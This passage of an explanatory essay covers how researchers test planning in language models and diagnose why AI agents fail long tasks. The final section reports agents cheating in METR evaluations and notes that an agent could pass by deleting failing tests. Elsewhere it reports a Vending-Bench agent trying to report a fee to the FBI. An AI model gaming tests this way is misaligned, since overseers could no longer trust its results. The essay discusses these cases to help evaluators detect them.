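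In *Evaluating Cognitive Maps and Planning in Large Language Models with CogEval* (2023), Momennejad, Hasanbeig and colleagues adapted a different kind of planning test, in which people learn a layout and then choose a route through it. In one text version, a lobby leads to two chains of rooms, one ending in a chest with $10 and the other in a chest with $50. The model has to choose a room, then choose again after the experimenter moves the money or changes where a door leads.

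GPT-4 averaged 0.99 out of 1 on one-step routes, 0.82 on two-step routes and 0.55 on three-step routes. It did much worse on layouts made of tightly connected clusters. When it had to find the shortest path to a place one cluster away, it failed in all 30 runs at the least random setting. It could list which places were connected, but its routes used connections that didn't exist, took detours or looped.

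Momennejad and colleagues chose these experiments partly because they considered them established measures of human planning. But the participants in those experiments had learned the layout gradually, by watching videos or sequences of pictures. They never did the text versions, so the study couldn't show how hard those were for people.

### Why validity in people isn't enough

The evidence that tower scores reflect planning comes from people. People with frontal lobe damage tend to score lower than healthy people, and chess players score higher than people who don't play. This evidence supports conclusions about other people because they have similar brains and learned about the world in similar ways. Similarly, a growth chart can give a fair estimate of a child's age from their height, but it would be useless for a pony, even if the pony's height were measured accurately.

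Norms are also hard to apply to AI models. Some of the Italian tests adjust scores for age and education, so Loconte and colleagues had to assign the models an age and a level of education. For verbal reasoning, they treated each model as a person aged 31 to 45 with more than 15 years of schooling, because this gave the largest penalty. That was a cautious choice, but language models have no age or schooling. Llama 2 had a further disadvantage because Italian made up only 0.11% of its main training data, and it sometimes answered in invented mixtures of Italian and English.

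A test can measure a different ability in a model than in a person. In the digit span test, people hear or see a list of digits and repeat it from memory, usually managing about seven. de Langis, Park and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Robust Cognitive Evaluation of LLMs*, gave this test to six models, which were nearly perfect even with 50 digits. The digits were still in the models' input, so the task required copying more than remembering.

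The same models did badly on the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, which requires working out a hidden sorting rule from feedback and noticing when it changes. They sorted 27–44% of the cards correctly, compared with 70–80% for people. De Langis and colleagues left out reasoning models and didn't ask for step-by-step reasoning, because people take these tests under time pressure. That seems fair, but nobody knows how much written reasoning corresponds to a second of human thought.

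### The same test in words and pictures

Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, tested how much the format matters. Their NeuroCognition benchmark includes card sorting, Raven's matrices and a spatial working memory test, but no tower task. In the spatial working memory test, a person opens boxes one at a time to find hidden tokens. Once a box has held a particular token, that token won't appear there again, so a good solver remembers which boxes to avoid.

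The researchers gave the tests to ten models, and small groups of people took them for comparison. On the box task, the models could see a full record of their earlier moves. The score rewards finding tokens and penalises avoidable errors:

score = (tokens found / tokens required) × (1 − errors / valid guesses).

A solver who finds 18 of 24 tokens and makes 20 errors in 100 guesses scores 0.75 × 0.8, or 0.60. The table gives average scores on the hard version, which has 12 boxes and 24 tokens. The 11 people in the last row also had the record of earlier moves.

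| Solver | Boxes described in text | Boxes shown in a picture |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.00 | 0.63 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.00 | 0.79 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.87 | 0.01 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.98 | 0.01 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 0.76 | 0.14 |
| People | 0.97 | 0.96 |

People averaged 0.90 across all versions of the task without the record, and they blamed their errors on forgetting. With the record, they averaged 0.98. Haznitrama and colleagues concluded that people struggle to remember the state of the boxes, while models have trouble using information they already have.

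The second half of that conclusion doesn't fit the table well. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro used the information perfectly when it came as text. Claude Sonnet 4 failed the picture version mostly because, in about 127 of 144 guesses, it named a box that didn't exist or gave an answer the program couldn't read. The researchers count these errors as failures of basic reading and instruction-following, and report that they were more common in the weaker models. The picture version is therefore a poor test of working memory for those models.

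Raven's matrices were easier for people as pictures but easier for GPT-5 as text. In an earlier study, people solved 81% of the picture puzzles, while the nine people who tried the new text puzzles solved about 44%. GPT-5 solved 54% of the text puzzles when it could choose from eight answers, but averaged 28% across the seven kinds of picture puzzle. It therefore did better than people on the text version and far worse on the picture version, although both are supposed to measure fluid intelligence.

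When models had to write out the missing item instead of choosing it, GPT-5's score rose from 54% to about 61%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 56% to 39%. Which model ranked higher therefore depended on the answer format.

### Familiar puzzles in disguise

A model may also recall a puzzle's solution instead of working it out. This can happen when the test or its solution is in the model's training data, which is called contamination. The Tower of Hanoi is an extreme case because textbooks and websites have published its solution for decades. A similar problem arises when a person has taken a test before, but the tester can ask whether they have.

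One remedy is to disguise the puzzle. *Artificial Neuropsychology* (Vazquez, 2023), which its author later withdrew, compared three GPT models with five programmers. All the models found the shortest solution to the three-disk Tower of Hanoi. Vazquez then presented a similar puzzle as a story about moving water filters between three holes. A filter would break the one beneath it only if it weighed more than twice as much. The filters weighed 1, 2 and 3 units, so the middle one could safely rest on the smallest.

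That change allows a solution in five moves instead of the Tower of Hanoi's seven. The solver can put the smallest filter in the second hole and the middle one on top of it, move the largest to the third hole, and then move the other two onto it. The models used the familiar seven-move method. In all three attempts with a hint that this wasn't the Tower of Hanoi, GPT-4 gave a four-move answer that broke the filters. The programmers averaged 6.4 moves without the hint and 6.0 with it, so they didn't always find the five-move solution either.

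Because Vazquez changed a rule as well as the story, the models' errors may reflect trouble setting aside a habit as much as reliance on memory. Mystery Blocksworld, an earlier and better-known disguised puzzle, keeps the original rules. Karthik Valmeekam, Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues replaced the words in an ordinary block-stacking puzzle with unrelated ones, so that picking up a block became "attack" and putting it down became "succumb". The two versions would be equally hard for a planning program that does not use the meanings of words. GPT-4 solved about 34% of the ordinary problems but only about 4% of the disguised ones, even with a worked example.

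Reasoning models narrowed the gap. In 2024 the same group found that OpenAI's o1-preview solved about 98% of the ordinary problems and 53% of the disguised ones. In *The 2025 Planning Performance of Frontier Large Language Models*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp tested newer models on a wider range of planning problems. GPT-5 solved about as many as LAMA, a well-established planning program. Disguising the words still lowered the models' scores, but by less than in earlier studies.

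Disguising a test can make it harder, so a drop in score doesn't prove that a model had memorised the answers. Someone who has to remember that "attack" means "pick up" has more to keep track of. Millière and Rathkopf (2024) discuss a dispute over this problem in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*. Taylor Webb and colleagues found that models matched or beat people at letter analogies, such as working out what MNO becomes if ABC becomes ABE. Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell then found that the models did worse with a shuffled alphabet, and concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb's group replied that the shuffled version requires counting positions in an unfamiliar list, which models did badly without a tool.

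A better disguise would change a puzzle's surface while adding as little work as possible. The tester could also give people both versions. If they slow down or make more mistakes on the disguised version, some of the models' drop in performance may come from the disguise itself.

### One factor across 156 models

Haznitrama and colleagues also looked for a general ability behind models' scores. They collected results for 156 models on ten benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing AI models, and ran a factor analysis, a method for estimating latent variables. A single factor accounted for 75% of the variation. The benchmarks covered science, mathematics, coding and similar skills, but did not include the three NeuroCognition tests.

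When researchers find a general factor in people, they ask what makes some people better than others at many different tasks. A general factor across models could appear simply because a large group of models mixes small ones with large ones and old ones with new ones. Similarly, in a group of children aged five to fifteen, shoe size and vocabulary rise together because older children have bigger feet and know more words. If developers improve science, mathematics and coding with each release, scores in those subjects will rise together even if the skills depend on different mechanisms inside the model.

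Models also aren't independent in the way that unrelated people are. One developer may release several sizes and versions of a model with much the same design and training data. For an average taken over groups of similar members, statisticians estimate the number of independent cases as

effective number = n / (1 + (m − 1)r),

where n is the total, m is the size of each group and r is how alike the members are. If 156 models came from 13 families of 12, with a similarity of 0.8 within each family, they would carry about as much information as 16 independent models. These family sizes and the similarity are invented, and a factor analysis needs a more complicated correction, but the direction is the same. The factor may still predict how a new model will do on these benchmarks, which is useful to someone choosing a model.

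Such a factor is little help in predicting how a model will do on a particular test, as the benchmark's own results show. Across the ten models, the average NeuroCognition score correlated at 0.86 with the average of 11 standard benchmarks, but scores on the picture matrices correlated with that average at only 0.09. Qwen3-VL-235B did best on those matrices, with about 49%, but scored close to zero on the picture version of the box task.

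The researchers also paired their tests with others that were supposed to need the same ability. Card sorting correlated at 0.24 with a test of switching between tasks, and the box task at 0.43 with a test of tracking information through a long text. With only ten models, a correlation has to reach about 0.63 to be statistically significant, and neither did. The results therefore neither confirm nor rule out that the paired tests measure the same ability.

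### Two ways to misjudge a model

Psychologists distinguish competence, the underlying ability, from performance, what someone does on a particular occasion. An anxious student may fail an exam despite knowing the material, and a student who cheats may pass without knowing it. Millière and Rathkopf argue that AI researchers use this distinction mostly to discount good results, and should also consider that a model may fail a test despite having the ability.

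They warn against two errors. The first is to assume that a model failed a test because it lacked the ability being tested, when an incidental demand of the test may have caused the failure. For example, models often do worse when asked which of two sentences is grammatical than when researchers check which sentence the model treats as more probable. Answering the question requires the model to judge grammar explicitly, which is a separate skill. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a similar case, in which a model couldn't answer a false-belief test in the required format but may have shown the relevant ability in the probabilities it gave to possible answers.

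Other incidental causes of failure lie in the model or in the limits on its use. A model may fail because it has too little room to reason before it answers, or because memorised answers compete with a general method it has also learned. Millière and Rathkopf describe small networks trained on a form of arithmetic. The networks had already developed a general method but kept making errors until later training removed what they had memorised.

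The second error is to dismiss a model's success because it didn't solve the problem as a person would. Millière and Rathkopf think the important question is how general the method is. An unfamiliar procedure counts as addition if it is general, but looking up every sum in a memorised table doesn't, because it would fail on a new sum. By that standard, a memorised list of Tower of Hanoi moves doesn't count for much, since it fails from a new starting position.

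Their first warning could let a determined defender blame any failure on some incidental demand. To avoid that, a researcher should change only the suspected demand and check whether performance improves. Even then, whether a demand such as keeping track of the disks is incidental depends on how the researcher defines planning, as it did with the frontal patients.

### How benchmark designers define what they measure

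Tests written for AI models have these problems too. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading research conferences. About 78% of the papers defined what their benchmark was meant to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Only 53% offered evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to, and only 16% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare models. The review left out benchmarks that companies published outside these conferences.

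Some of the weaknesses resemble task impurity in the tower tests. About a fifth of the benchmarks required answers in a particular format, which can be difficult for a model. Bean and colleagues recommend testing that skill separately and letting models retry after a formatting mistake. They also note that a mathematics exam taken without calculators uses numbers that make the arithmetic easy. A high score on it is therefore weak evidence that a model can handle larger numbers.

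Their main example is GSM8K, a widely used set of school mathematics problems. They consider it a generally valid test of school mathematics, but think researchers should be more careful about treating its scores as evidence of logical reasoning. When other researchers wrote new questions of the same kind, models' scores fell significantly, probably because contamination had raised the original scores.

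### Looking inside the model

Models also have advantages as test subjects. A tester can give a model the same problem hundreds of times without practice effects, because each run can start with no memory of the last. Repeated runs can reveal instability that a single score would not show. On the easy picture version of the box task, Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 0.41 over three runs with a standard deviation of 0.38. A tester can also record everything a model writes and, with some models, the probability it assigned to each alternative.

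The largest advantage is that researchers can change a model's internal state and see what happens. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Anthropic, 2025) examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku writes rhyming couplets. Given a first line that ended in "grab it", the model wrote a second line that ended in "rabbit". It could have looked for a rhyme only at the end of the second line, or chosen the rhyme first and written the line to reach it.

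The researchers found internal activity associated with "rabbit" and "habit" at the end of the first line, before the model had written any of the second. That alone is weak evidence because, as Millière and Rathkopf warn, a pattern found inside a network sometimes contributes little to what the network does. So the team suppressed "rabbit", and the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". When they inserted "green" instead, it wrote a sensible line that ended in "green". In a test on 25 poems, the model ended its line with the inserted word about 70% of the time.

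This is much stronger evidence of planning than a good couplet, because the chosen word affected the words that came before it. But the planning was on a small scale. The model chose a word and wrote one line leading to it, whereas someone solving a tower puzzle has to work out how each move changes which moves are possible next.

Later work suggests that not every model plans its rhymes. In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, also from 2025, Nainani and colleagues found that Gemma-2-2B, a much smaller model from Google, improvised its rhymes, although it sometimes planned ahead when writing short programs. We therefore can't tell from a finished couplet alone whether a model planned it, just as we can't tell from seven correct moves on the Tower of Hanoi whether the solver used goal recursion or the smallest-disk rule.

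## How can one tell why an AI agent failed a long task?

An AI agent is an AI model that acts over many steps with tools, such as a code editor or a browser. Developers often test agents on long-horizon tasks, which need many dependent steps before anyone can judge the result. When a language model fails the Tower of Hanoi, a simulator can find the first illegal move. But an agent that spends hours rewriting a program may leave a log of thousands of actions, including many mistakes that it later fixed. The usual scores measure only whether the finished program works.

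### How long a task can an agent finish?

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, introduced the best-known of these scores, the 50% time horizon, in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). An agent's 50% time horizon is the length of the tasks it would complete on half its attempts, measured by how long they take a human expert. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people, so the horizon doesn't measure how long an agent works.

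METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt the tasks, and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. (Times of one hour and four hours average two hours this way.) For some tasks it has only an expert's estimate. It then runs the agent six times on each task and fits a curve that falls smoothly as tasks get longer:

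P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b),

where t is the human time, h is the agent's 50% horizon and b is how steeply success falls. When t equals h, the chance of success is one half, whatever b is.

The estimates have grown quickly and become less precise. A January article from METR (2026) gives Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of about 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) puts the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months after Opus 4.5, at about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval is so wide because METR had few very long tasks and the newest models could already do most of the others. In March, METR (2026) reported that fixing one mistake in its statistics had lowered its estimates of recent models' horizons by up to 20%.

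By May, METR was warning that its tasks couldn't support measurements above 16 hours. In November it published an update using longer tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons double roughly every 3.6 months. Most of the human times for the new tasks are estimates.

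The estimated speed of improvement is more robust than any single horizon estimate. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, redid the analysis with several treatments of the human times. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, but counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%.

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) measures finished work more directly. Mazeika and colleagues gave agents real projects that freelancers had completed for pay, such as product designs and animations, and counted how often people judged the agent's work at least as good as the freelancer's. The best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects in October 2025, but this figure is too old to describe current agents.

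The growth in time horizons is good evidence that agents can complete much longer tasks than they could a year earlier. Neither measure explains why agents still fail, for the same reason that a tower score doesn't explain why a patient failed. METR found that horizons for tasks that involve operating a computer by looking at its screen were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software tasks, partly because the models saw poorly. Someone who knew only the horizon might have blamed poor planning. Mazeika and colleagues sorted the early failures on their index into corrupted files, unfinished work, poor quality and inconsistencies, but these categories describe the flaws in the work, not their causes. An agent might hand in half a project because it planned badly, forgot the other half or ran out of time.

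### Is every minute equally risky?

The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple account of METR's data in *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025). He suggested that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, counted in human time. Its chance of success would then halve each time the task grew by one horizon:

P(success) = 2^(−t / h).

This is the same compounding of small errors, but over minutes instead of moves. It would happen if a long task were a series of smaller ones and failing any of them meant failing the whole task. The table compares Ord's rule with a METR-style curve for an agent with a two-hour horizon and b set to 1.

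| Human time | METR's kind of curve | Constant failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 80% | 84% |
| 1 hour | 67% | 71% |
| 2 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 4 hours | 33% | 25% |
| 8 hours | 20% | 6% |
| 16 hours | 11% | 0.4% |

The two are hard to tell apart on short tasks. Under Ord's rule, this agent would succeed 99% of the time only on tasks of less than two minutes. METR can't check that prediction. It estimated in a January article that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 very different tasks at each length, almost none of them faulty.

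Repeated runs are a more practical check, and they count against the simple version of Ord's account. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Under Ord's rule, its chance of success on tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours is between 63% and 40%. If it runs each of these tasks six times, it should succeed every time or fail every time on no more than about 7% of them. But GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks and failed every time on another third.

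So tasks of the same length vary enormously in difficulty for an agent. Ord could give each task its own failure rate, but then length would no longer be the main explanation for failure.

Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI models and also found that a constant failure rate fit poorly. Among tasks that take humans between about two and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for the models. If the failure rate were constant, an agent that succeeds on 50% of 30-minute tasks would succeed on 95% of two-minute ones. A constant failure rate may still suit tasks like the Tower of Hanoi, where Pushkin and Abbé found no especially risky steps.

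Ord also noticed that people's success rate fell more slowly than the rule predicts as tasks got longer, and suggested that people might be better than AI agents at repairing their mistakes. METR's data on people are weak evidence for this, because its experts often failed for reasons unrelated to the task.

Even a perfect fit to the failure data would not show why the agent failed. If a fleet of lorries breaks down at a constant rate per mile, a mechanic can't tell from that rate whether to look at the tyres or the engines.

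### A vending machine and a pile of blocks

In *Vending-Bench*, Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson (2025) examined how AI agents fail when running a simulated vending machine. The agent orders stock by email, sets prices, collects the cash and pays a daily fee of $2. No single decision is difficult, but a run can last for months of simulated time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet started each run with $500 and ended with about $2,200 on average over five runs, but it sold nothing in its worst run.

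In one bad run, the model treated an order as delivered before it had arrived, so its attempts to restock the machine failed. It could have recovered by waiting, but instead it declared the business closed. When the simulation kept charging the daily fee, the model tried to report the charge to the FBI as a crime. The trouble began with a wrong belief about where the stock was, although a reader of the log might blame the model's planning.

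When the context window (the limited amount of text that a model can take in at once) fills up, the oldest messages drop out. Backlund and Petersson found no clear correlation between the point where the window filled and the point where a run broke down, so a sudden loss of memory is unlikely to explain most of the breakdowns. Memory loss could still be a cause, because a run could lose an important message early and break down only weeks later.

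In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025) asked whether models fail at a whole task even when they can do all of its parts. They define goal-directedness as the extent to which a model uses its abilities towards a given goal.

In one task, the model gets three, four or five blocks and has to build the tallest possible tower from two of them. Each block is between 5 and 10 cm tall. The model can measure each block any number of times, but each reading is off by about 10%. For a 10 cm block, the typical error is 1 cm after one reading, and averaging ten readings reduces it to about 0.3 cm.

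The researchers first gave each model the measuring job alone and recorded its errors. They then simulated 10,000 towers by adding errors of that size to the true heights and picking the two blocks that seemed tallest. This is the result to expect from a model that measures as carefully within the larger task as it does in the separate test. They compared it with what the model actually built:

goal-directedness = (actual − random) / (potential − random).

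Here "random" is the average height from picking two blocks blindly. If random picks average 15 cm, the model's towers average 16.2 cm, and full use of its measuring ability would give 17 cm, the score is (16.2 − 15) / (17 − 15), or 0.6. A model that measures poorly can still score 1 if its towers are as tall, on average, as its measuring ability allows.

All the models took fewer measurements when measuring was only the first stage of a larger task. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably measure again, but continued without doing so. Two of its readings were 10.17 and 10.29 cm, which are much too close to rank those blocks given the measurement error. The researchers checked and found that the longer text of the larger task couldn't explain the drop in measurements.

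Another task required models to choose an arrangement and then build it despite random disturbances. No model did this perfectly, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash did about as well as their separate abilities at choosing and building allowed. When GPT-4o only had to build a given arrangement, it made almost no errors, but it did no better than the other models on the whole task. Two models with similar final scores could therefore need different fixes.

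The calculation works only if a model knows how to put the parts together. If it doesn't, a low score reflects poor planning rather than unused ability. Everitt and colleagues read the logs and found that the models nearly always had the right approach. On three of the four tasks, however, the researchers had to nudge the models to consider more than their first arrangement, and considering alternatives is part of planning. Training that rewards short answers could also lead a model to stop measuring early. When the researchers told Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it", it improved but remained well short of its potential. All eight models date from spring 2025 or earlier, and the researchers left out reasoning models because these often made up the environment's replies.

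Reports from 2026 cover much stronger agents and more realistic work, but they show where agents fail more clearly than why. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, studied agents inside the company. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs, 46% of research tasks that take a person two to four hours, and only a quarter of complex coding tasks for inference (running finished models). The same month, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

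Judgement seems to be one weak point. Faisal describes a new METR task in which models had to design an evaluation that METR could use. METR's staff didn't think any of the designs were good enough to use, although the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, came close. As with planning a couple's finances, the solver has to decide what a good answer looks like.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that the gap between tests and real work is very large. At an 80% success rate, he finds that horizons extrapolated from METR's chart are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's. Some of that gap may come from the extrapolation, which uses models' scores on a different index instead of METR's own measurements. Real work is also messier than METR's tasks, less clearly specified and more dependent on knowledge of the project, so one can't tell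 from the comparison which of these differences shortens the horizon.

### Changing one thing at a time

Someone investigating a single failed task can borrow from all of these studies, and from the experiments on patients, by running the task again with one thing changed. Suppose an agent has to move a 40-file billing program from an old database library to a new one. A run succeeds if every test passes and nothing still uses the old library. This example and its success rates are invented.

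| Condition | Successes in 50 runs |
|---|---|
| Nothing changed | 10 |
| Correct plan supplied | 12 |
| Record of the current state supplied | 31 |
| Reminder to finish every file, without the record | 13 |
| Same length, but no step that undoes progress | 14 |
| Simpler editing tool | 14 |
| Record and plan both supplied | 41 |

With 50 runs in each row, a difference of eight successes or fewer could easily be chance.

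The first step is to repeat the task unchanged. Ten successes in fifty runs show that the agent can do this migration, but not reliably. No successes would have suggested that the agent lacked a necessary ability or that the task was impossible, like the River Crossing puzzles with no solution. These runs still reveal little about other migrations, because on many of METR's tasks GPT-5 succeeded either every time or never.

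An engineer then writes out the correct order of work and puts it in the prompt, but the score hardly changes. A large rise would have suggested that the agent couldn't find a good plan by itself, though a written plan also gives the agent facts about the program, such as which files use the old library. With so little change, the agent may have already known what to do, as critics argued when Shojaee and colleagues supplied the method for the Tower of Hanoi, or something else may go wrong before a better plan can help.

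Supplying the current state makes the biggest difference. When a separate program lists after every step which files the agent has converted and which tests fail, successes rise from 10 to 31. This supports poor state tracking as an explanation. But the list might work only because it reminds the agent that there is more to do, much as an alarm might help a patient with the Six Elements test. In the row with a bare reminder, the reminder helps little, which counts against this explanation. The list also has to add to what the agent can already see. When Schepanowski and Ling showed models the current board but removed their earlier work, the models got stuck in loops.

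The migration also contains a goal-subgoal conflict. Early on, the agent writes an adapter that lets converted and unconverted files work together. It must later remove the adapter before it can convert the last few files, which temporarily breaks tests that had passed. In the easier version, the agent makes the same number of edits but can wait until the end to remove the adapter. If the agent had done much better on this version, it would seem to have trouble with steps that undo visible progress. It would still be unclear whether it had looked too few steps ahead or forgotten why the step was needed, as it is with the frontal patients and the smallest disk. The harder version also produces more error messages, which could confuse an agent apart from the conflict.

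The ordinary editing tool requires exact line numbers, while the simpler one lets the agent rewrite a whole file. A clear improvement with the simpler tool would have suggested that the ordinary tool, rather than planning, caused the failures, just as several models' improvement on the box task after a change from pictures to text suggested that the picture format was the problem. However, an agent that rewrites a whole file sees its current contents again, so the simpler tool could also help by restoring lost information about the state.

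The last row of the table suggests that the agent also has a planning problem. The plan adds only two successes by itself but ten once the agent has the record, apparently because without the record the agent loses its place before a good plan can help. Testing each change only on its own would have missed this. The difference between 31 and 41 successes is just outside what chance would easily produce, so the comparison is worth repeating before anyone relies on it.

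### The first error that stayed

The comparisons show what helps on average. To find out what went wrong in a particular run, one can look for the first error that the agent never recovered from, because earlier errors did no lasting harm and many later ones resulted from it.

Logs are easy to misread because the strangest moment attracts attention. In the vending machine run, that moment was the agent's report to the FBI, which came long after its mistake about the delivery. A safer method is to save copies of the agent's work and its text so far at many points, restart it several times from each, and find where its chance of success drops.

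In a hypothetical failed migration, the agent's notes list file 23 as converted when it isn't. Nine of 20 restarts succeed from a copy saved just before that note, but only one of 20 succeeds from a copy saved just after it. When the engineer corrects that line in the second copy, ten of 20 restarts succeed. The correction is more informative than the drop because it shows that the false note caused the failures, not something else the agent did at the same moment.

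This takes a lot of computation, and with only 20 restarts, chance can move the apparent turning point by a few steps. Some runs have no single turning point because several small errors together make recovery impossible. Another run might also go wrong somewhere quite different. If most of the failed runs fail because of a false record of what the agent has finished, they support the same explanation as the jump from 10 to 31. If they fail because of many unrelated errors, state tracking may be only part of the explanation.

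Some restarts should also begin slightly before the point of failure, because starting earlier helped GPT-5.2 get past a hard step in Checker Jumping. An engineer who restarted an agent only at the hard step might conclude that the agent could never complete it.

### Passes that shouldn't count

An agent could also pass the migration test by deleting the tests that fail. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) reports that an automated review of GPT-5's reasoning detected many cases of cheating in METR's pre-release evaluation. Without further checks, a pass can therefore be weak evidence of ability.

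Cheating can distort a diagnosis as well as a score. The record that seemed to help the invented agent lists the failing tests, which is the information an agent would need to disable them. If 15 of the 31 successes with the record came from disabled tests, and none of the original 10 did, only 16 real successes would remain, and chance could explain the difference between 16 and 10. The engineer can guard against this by keeping a second set of tests where the agent can't reach them. METR flags suspicious runs with language models and keyword searches, and several people review them before it settles the scores.
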